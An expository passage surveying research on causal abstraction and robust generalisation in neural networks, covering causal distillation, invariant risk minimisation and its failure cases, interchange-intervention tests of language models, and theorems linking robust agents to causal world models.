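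A developer who can't write down an algorithm for a task may still have a large model that performs it well. In distillation, a small student model learns to imitate a large teacher. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) adds activation swaps to this process. The student serves as the high-level model and is trained to become a causal abstraction of the teacher.

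In their example, the base sentence is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". In both models, the researchers copy the second word's activations from the source to the base at matching layers. The teacher then predicts "pizza" and the student "salad", so training moves the student toward "pizza". The student only has to respond to the swap as the teacher does, whether or not the answer is correct.

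The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, and the students had six or three layers. Each training step swapped 30 per cent of the tokens in one randomly chosen layer of the student. With ordinary distillation, the six-layer student had a perplexity of 15.7. Matching every layer, using the same text, reduced this to 13.6. It also raised the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 75.8 to 76.7, and the share of exactly right answers on a question-answering test from 70.2 to 72.0 per cent. These are averages over 15 runs.

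The much larger gain reported for the three-layer student on the same test, from 26 to 59 per cent, is probably due to a copying error in the lower figure. The same number and standard deviation also appear in the table as a perplexity, and a related score on the test rose by only two points.

Wu and colleagues also report that their student scores 97 per cent as high on GLUE as a standard distilled model after training on 97 per cent less text. Ordinary distillation on the same reduced text already reaches 95 per cent, so the swaps account for little of this efficiency. Better scores also don't establish that the student works like the teacher. Establishing that would require testing the student with new swaps.

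### Explaining a classifier in words

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) train a language model, GPT-2, to explain the decisions of a frozen classifier for pictures with text, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. The classifier's encoder turns the input into a vector, and its final layers, the head, turn the vector into a label. GPT-2 receives the vector and writes an explanation. A small network condenses GPT-2's output into a new vector, from which a copy of the head has to predict the classifier's label.

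The loss has four parts. They penalise differences between the explanation and one written by a person, between the labels predicted by the original head and its copy, between the two heads' weights, and between the heads' responses when a random 20 per cent of their units take values from another input.

To test faithfulness, the researchers changed the vector until the classifier's answer changed, then checked whether the explainer's output contained the new answer. Their score combines this agreement with the share of outputs that contained any valid answer. The full method scored highest in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. Adding the last two parts of the loss raised the score from 41 to 76 in one combination and lowered it from 45 to 25 in another. All runs used the same random seed, so it's hard to know how much of this is chance.

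One classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that this reveals a shortcut. They may be right, but confirming it would require a further test, such as showing the classifier the same scene in colour.

The swaps constrain the two heads, and the copied head receives numbers computed from GPT-2's output. This part of the loss doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so the explainer can match the classifier's label and still give a bad reason. For one antisemitic meme, its output matched the classifier's label, "offensive", but gave the reason that the meme promoted stereotypes about Muslims.

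### Networks that experiment on themselves

IIT requires either an algorithm supplied by the developer or a teacher to copy, but in self-interventional learning, nobody supplies the structure. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) describes systems that disable or replace some of their own parts, record how their performance changes, and train a model to predict the effects of interventions they haven't tried.

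Testing parts in pairs is important because if two units do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both breaks the network. In an artificial network with known structure, Tomaszewski increased the number of paired interventions from 4 to 56. The average prediction error on untried interventions fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88, averaged over 30 runs. When he randomly reassigned the recorded effects to different interventions, the error was about five times as high, so the system had learned what particular interventions do. It identified essential, redundant and replaceable parts, but didn't reliably find parts that work only in combination.

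The predictions also helped the system choose which parts to reorganise better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than remembering the results of past interventions. On a standard image task, the method made the network no more robust than a direct search for repairs with the same budget did. A model of which parts matter also provides much less information than an algorithm would. It could predict that removing two units will harm performance without identifying the variable they encode.

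### Invariance across environments

Another approach uses differences between datasets to decide which features a network should rely on, without specifying its internal structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with pictures of cows and camels. In pictures from one country, 80 per cent of cows stand on grass, and in those from another, 90 per cent do. Because the link between cows and grass varies, it is probably incidental.

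Suppose also that cows and camels are equally common, that camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass, and that the pictures are so blurry that an animal's shape identifies it only 75 per cent of the time. In a third country, only 10 per cent of cows are on grass and only 10 per cent of camels are on sand.

| Guess based on | First country | Second country | Both together | Third country |
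|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training on the first two countries favours the background. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss in the country where it is higher, doesn't help, because 80 per cent is still better than 75.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input for which the same classifier w is the best one in every environment:

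minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every e.

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. If Φ keeps only the background, the best w for the first country gives a picture with grass an 80 per cent probability of showing a cow, and the best w for the second gives it 90 per cent. No single w is best in both, so IRM rejects this Φ. If Φ keeps only the shape, the right probability is 75 per cent in both countries, so the same w is best in both and this Φ passes. A Φ that discards everything also passes, but it has a higher loss.

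This problem is difficult to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The penalty measures how much making the output slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in each environment. Suppose cow and grass are coded as 1, camel and sand as −1, and the loss is squared error. The best multiple of the background code is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second. Using 0.7 in both gives gradients of 0.14 and −0.14, whose squares give a total penalty of 0.039λ. The best multiple of the shape code is 0.5 in both countries, so its penalty is 0. But its losses add up to 1.50, compared with 1.02 for the background, so shape has the lower total of loss and penalty only if λ is above about 12.

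The method has a causal motivation. The mechanism that produces Y stays the same under interventions on other variables, so a predictor that uses only the causes of Y should still work under them. In another example by the same researchers, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. A regression of Y on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. A regression on both features relies mostly on X₂, and its coefficient for X₁ is 0.09 in one environment and 0.05 in another. Setting X₂ to a million then changes the prediction from both features by more than 900,000 but doesn't affect the prediction from X₁ alone.

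### When an invariant predictor is the wrong one

If 85 per cent of cows had stood on grass in both countries, the background would have looked as stable as the cow's shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors.

Even when the environments vary, IRM can select a misleading representation. Suppose the sky also helps to identify the animal, because cows tend to appear under clouds and camels under clear skies. The sky is right 90 per cent of the time in the first country and 80 per cent in the second, while the background is right 80 per cent of the time in the first and 90 per cent in the second. If the two clues are independent for each animal, a picture with both grass and clouds shows a cow 97 per cent of the time in both countries. Among pictures where the clues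 disagree, half show cows in both countries. A representation that counts how many clues point to a cow is therefore invariant. It is right 85 per cent of the time, so IRM selects it over shape. In a country where each clue is right only 10 per cent of the time, the accuracy of this representation falls to 10 per cent.

A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in loss between environments. It would make the same mistake, since the loss is the same in both countries.

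*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves a more general result for a model with Gaussian features. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than features that vary between them. Otherwise, it relies on some of the varying features. Two countries were enough when only the background varied, but not when the sky varied too. For photographs with thousands of varying features, the theorem would require thousands of environments.

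Their result for non-linear predictors is worse. There is always a predictor that does almost as well as possible on the penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training distribution. In sufficiently different environments, however, it behaves like a predictor produced by ordinary training, and its accuracy is close to zero if the incidental correlations reverse. The theorem shows that a low loss can't rule out this predictor, but not that gradient descent will find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a counterexample with two binary features, in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse than another.

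These results limit a more encouraging theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) explains that the theorem guarantees invariance in all environments only when the models are linear and the training environments are diverse enough.

Experiments have also been discouraging. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who helped introduce IRM, later built DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that aim to generalise to new environments. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as IRM and the other specialised methods.

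Researchers still use invariance penalties. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) adds one to a method for generating counterfactual data, and proves that the result approaches the best invariant generator in a chosen class. The error bound includes a term for the effect of enforcing stability, and the proof assumes that the penalty captures a causally invariant relationship. The method still needs informative environments.

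### What the developer has to know

IRM requires a record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely destroy this information by shuffling their data. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose creators mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would be similar.

Even a correct invariant predictor can be less accurate than one that uses background, because it ignores clues that often work. In the first two countries, relying on shape instead of background lowers accuracy from 85 to 75 per cent. A developer who expects to use the classifier only in those countries would do better with one that relies on background.

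IIT requires someone to know the right algorithm, and the training data may not reveal a wrong choice. With only two shapes, for example, the crossed algorithm solves hierarchical equality as well as the pairwise one. A developer could impose the crossed algorithm and bring both the task loss and the swap loss close to zero, but a network that kept using it would make mistakes once a third shape appeared.

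## Whether a discovered algorithm predicts behaviour on new inputs

Even when a researcher has found the right algorithm, the network can follow it on every tested input and do something else on a new one.

One extra term is enough to cause this in the hand-built ReLU network for hierarchical equality. The network codes the circle, triangle and square as 0, 1 and 2, computes the distances p and q between the objects in each pair, and answers yes when its output Y is 0. We change only the output's mechanism:

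Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q) + ReLU(x₁ − 2).

When the first object is one of the three shapes, x₁ is at most 2 and the new term is 0. Interchange interventions don't change this, because they take all their values from runs on the same shapes. So the modified network passes all 531,441 tests that the original passes.

Now we code a pentagon as 3. Given pentagon, pentagon, square, square, the original network correctly answers yes. In the modified network the new term is 1, so it answers no. The pairwise algorithm is an equally good abstraction of both networks on the old inputs, but it predicts the response to the pentagon only for the original network.

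Ordinary training can leave terms like this in a network, because it never adjusts the weights from an input unit that was always 0.

Geiger, Harding and Icard note that constructive abstraction requires interventions to stay within what the model does on its input space. A claim about a network's algorithm should therefore name the inputs it covers. Extending the claim to a pentagon requires a further assumption, for example that the network has no terms that affect its output only on untested inputs. We can check this assumption by reading the formula for Y, but not by reading a language model's billions of weights.

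### The right answer from the wrong variable

An abstraction can also misdescribe a network even on the inputs researchers tested. Suppose a classifier for cows and camels has a unit G that is 1 for grass and 0 for sand, and outputs "cow" when G is 1. In every test picture, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A researcher proposes that the network recognises the animal's shape, stores the result in a variable S and uses S to choose its output. She aligns S with G.

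With a camel as the base and a cow as the source, the proposed algorithm predicts "cow". Swapping G also produces "cow", and every other swap matches the algorithm's prediction too. The algorithm therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100 per cent, even though it uses shape to determine the answer and shape has no effect on this network.

The explanation that a network recognises cows by shape, when it actually uses the background, can be limited to pictures in which shape and background agree. Its predictions are then correct, and such narrow explanations can be useful because networks often learn rules that work only on typical inputs. But the explanation is still wrong about how the network works. The network uses the grass to recognise a cow on grass, so repainting the background changes its answer. To find the mistake, a researcher has to vary shape and background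 separately, which requires pictures unlike the original ones.

### Checking whether the mechanism still runs

A verified abstraction guarantees nothing about a model's behaviour on new inputs, but it may still predict that behaviour well. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The paper took mechanisms that explain the model's correct answers to familiar prompts and used them to predict which of its answers to unfamiliar prompts would be correct.

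The researchers used five tasks, in which the model had to pick out the name that appears only once in a sentence, say whether a price lies in a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction to pretend to know nothing about Harry Potter. They then changed the prompts without changing the correct method, for example by adding typos or using another currency.

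The main method, counterfactual simulation, starts by using distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate a variable on prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose one of these prompts mentions Anna and then Ben, and Ben gives a book to someone. The right answer is Anna, so the variable records that the answer is the first of the two people mentioned. A new prompt uses Chinese names, Li Bai and then Du Fu, and Li Bai gives the book away. The model answers Du Fu, the second person mentioned.

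The researchers copy the variable's activations from the new run into the run on Anna and Ben. If the model computed the position in the new prompt as it does in familiar ones, the answer changes to Ben. They repeat this with k familiar prompts, and the score is

(1/k) Σ [answer after the swap = answer the algorithm predicts],

where each bracket is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A high score predicts that the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

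The method requires knowing which position the variable should hold, and the researchers infer this either from the new prompt or from the model's answer to it. Inferring it from the prompt has little practical use, because anyone who can work out the position can check the answer directly.

Value probing, a method that needs less computation, trains a linear classifier to distinguish the variable's values on familiar prompts. If the classifier has low confidence on a new prompt, the method predicts that the model will make a mistake.

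Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two that don't require knowing the algorithm. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

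| Change to the prompts | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Example cities all from one country | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Extra option, "The correct answer is A" | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter question rephrased | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten settings that Huang and colleagues tried, but its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts. On ordinary price questions, the probe scored higher than simulation (0.96 versus 0.91). Changing the currency lowered the probe's score by 0.33 and simulation's by 0.05.

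Knowing where the variable is wasn't enough either, since a probe trained on its activations also fell from 0.96 to 0.69 when the currency changed. Simulation probably held up better because it tests what the activations do in the network, whereas a probe learns whatever pattern separates right from wrong answers in its training data.

Another experiment varied the strength of the change. The prompts gave two examples from a single country, then asked which country a city was in. The model was right 89 per cent of the time with examples from Vietnam and 72 per cent of the time with examples from Suriname. The best confidence score fell from 0.93 with Vietnam to 0.74 with Suriname, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

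Alignments with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally gave better predictions, but this relationship disappeared as IIA approached 100 per cent. Some early layers had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes those variables easily even when it goes on to answer incorrectly. When two alignments have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues suggest choosing the one that predicts better.

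Simulation runs the model many times on each new prompt to check whether a known mechanism still works, so it doesn't forecast behaviour from the algorithm alone. It can also miss faults that occur after the variable. In our modified equality network, we can copy H₁ and H₂ from the run on pentagon, pentagon, square, square into a run on circle, triangle, square, square. The answer changes from no to yes, as the algorithm predicts for a first pair that matches. The variable is correct, but the network still answers the original pentagon input incorrectly.

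The method also depends on how much researchers know about the algorithm. On familiar multiple-choice questions, which cover 57 subjects and share little except their format, simulation scored 0.79 and confidence scored 0.81.

### Measuring a bias by further training

The rule a model learns from a few fine-tuning examples depends on the bias it acquired in earlier training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, measure this bias without looking inside the model. They propose a world model, defined as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. They then fine-tune the foundation model on small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and examine its predictions for other inputs.

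In one test, an agent starts at the left end of a line with five positions, and the model sees only its moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. If the model generalises by position, it should give these two sequences the same label, whatever the random labels were. After repeating this with 100 datasets, the researchers compute two quantities:

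same-state score = P(predictions match | same state),

different-state score = 1 − P(predictions match | different states).

A model needs to do well on both scores, since one that always predicts 1 would get a perfect same-state score. The researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained to predict the next move always gave a legal move as its top prediction, but it scored 0.48 for sequences with the same final position, up from 0.27 without that training.

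### From orbits to forces

The main experiment concerns the step from Kepler, who described the paths of the planets, to Newton, who explained them with a law of force that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of positions for planets orbiting a sun, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

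They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the predictions elsewhere were poor. They also fine-tuned the model on thousands of simulated systems and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and predicted from the two most similar known cases, led to Newton's law in all five samples.

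This comparison gave the simple method an advantage. A planet of mass m₂ accelerates at F/m₂ = Gm₁/r². Its mass cancels, so its path reveals almost nothing about that mass, even though the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, whose paths do reveal the masses, but the resulting formula was still wrong. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. The difficulty of inferring mass therefore weakens the comparison but doesn't explain the transformer's failure.

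A network with a suitable inductive bias can do better. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data.

### Criticisms of the test

The scores depend on the fine-tuning as well as on the model. For a transformer trained on the board game Othello, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500 lowered the same-state score from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised the different-state score from 0.36 to 0.85. IIA similarly depends on the alignment map.

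A model can also score badly and still have learned something useful about the states. In Othello the state is the whole board, and the model sees only the list of moves. One study compared a transformer that had learned to predict moves with one that started from random weights. It tested both on identifying which colour has more tiles, a new task that depends on the board.

| Othello transformer | Same-state score | Different-state score | Accuracy on the new task |
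|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |

Training on moves improved performance on the new task enormously, yet it lowered the different-state score and left the other unchanged.

Vafa and colleagues claim that models with better scores transfer better to new tasks. They report correlations of up to 0.97 between performance and a ratio of the two scores, but omit the signs. The correlations between this ratio and accuracy, recalculated from their published scores, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96 for the three tasks, so a better ratio went with worse accuracy. An untrained network with an extreme ratio accounts for much of this, but the correlations are also negative among the five trained models alone. The claim about transfer therefore has little support, though this doesn't affect the experiment with orbits.

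The test also requires a proposed world model, just as DAS requires a proposed algorithm. A low score shows that the model doesn't generalise by the proposed states, but not what it uses instead. The researchers found a partial answer for Othello, where models tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to predict the whole board, it often got details of the board wrong but the legal moves right. A model that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to distinguish boards with the same legal moves at that point in the game.

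### What robust behaviour implies

Another approach works out what a system must have learned if it succeeds on new distributions. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes decisions to maximise utility. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best possible decisions. They prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

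The proof extracts the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct bet on whether a machine is running, and pressing a button starts the machine 80 per cent of the time. We tell the agent that we have pressed the button and will then cut the power with probability q. The chance that the machine is running is 0.8(1 − q), so the best bet changes from "running" to "stopped" when q reaches 0.375. If the agent changes its bet there, we can calculate that the button works with probability 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. Repeating the test without pressing the button shows how much the button affects the machine. If the "button" were only an indicator light that the machine controls, forcing it on or off would not change the agent's bets.

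The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on all the variables in the environment, where a local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others. Its decisions must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers classification but not driving a car. The best decision must also depend on the distribution, and the proof excludes a few finely balanced environments. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred, but this only strengthens the result, because any knowledge an agent needs for known shifts is also needed for unknown ones.

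If the agent is optimal, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that influences the utility. If its regret is small but not zero, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under any of these shifts.

The theorem implies nothing about what the CoinRun agent had learned, because that agent had high regret once the coin moved.

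### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the argument to agents whose actions do change the environment. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and for every such goal the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

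√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When P = 0.5, goals with 51 sub-goals limit the error to 0.1 for an optimal agent. An agent that succeeds half as often needs 101 sub-goals for the same limit.

The proof again uses the agent's choices. In a simplified example, an agent will try a door 100 times and must choose whether to aim for it to open more than 60 times or at most 60 times. Its choice indicates whether the door opens more or less than about 60 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because their choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

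In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The extension applies only to environments that the agent can observe completely. It requires less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem, because an agent can plan with the probability of each next state without knowing whether one part of that state causes another. Results of this type are often called *selection theorems*, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) studies them for decisions under uncertainty.

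Neither theorem shows how the agent encodes its model. Both concern the information in its decisions, so a table listing the right decision for every shift or goal would satisfy them just as well as a program that reasons about causes would. Richens and colleagues state that their result proves that a world model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

They also warn that studies of activations risk circular reasoning. Such studies change the network's internal representation of the world and check whether its behaviour changes to match, but according to the 2024 theorem, a system that adapts correctly to interventions must already have a causal model. The warning applies to a researcher who assumes that the behaviour will match. Interchange interventions test that assumption, and their accuracy (IIA) can be low.

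### Three kinds of evidence about Othello

Richens and Everitt describe an earlier study of a GPT model that had learned to predict legal Othello moves. The model's activations represented the board, and changing this representation changed the predicted moves to match, even for boards outside the training distribution. A model can use the board to choose its next move without relying on the whole board when it learns something new from 100 examples, so this result does not contradict the poor scores that Vafa and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Othello models.

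The internal evidence is therefore more useful for predicting a model's answers in its original task, and fine-tuning for predicting what it will learn next. Neither is enough to conclude that a model has or lacks a world model in general. The theorems can't establish this for Othello either, because predicting legal moves falls far short of the robustness they require.

The theorems assume success under many shifts, so they also can't predict that a network will succeed. But they do show when some failure is unavoidable. Suppose the training data show only that a light on a machine is usually on when the machine is running. The light could be a switch that starts the machine or an indicator that the machine controls. If someone turns the light on by hand, the best prediction is "running" if the light is a switch, but "stopped" if it is an indicator and the machine is usually idle. The training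 data fit both cases, so no training method can guarantee the right prediction without more data or a further assumption.
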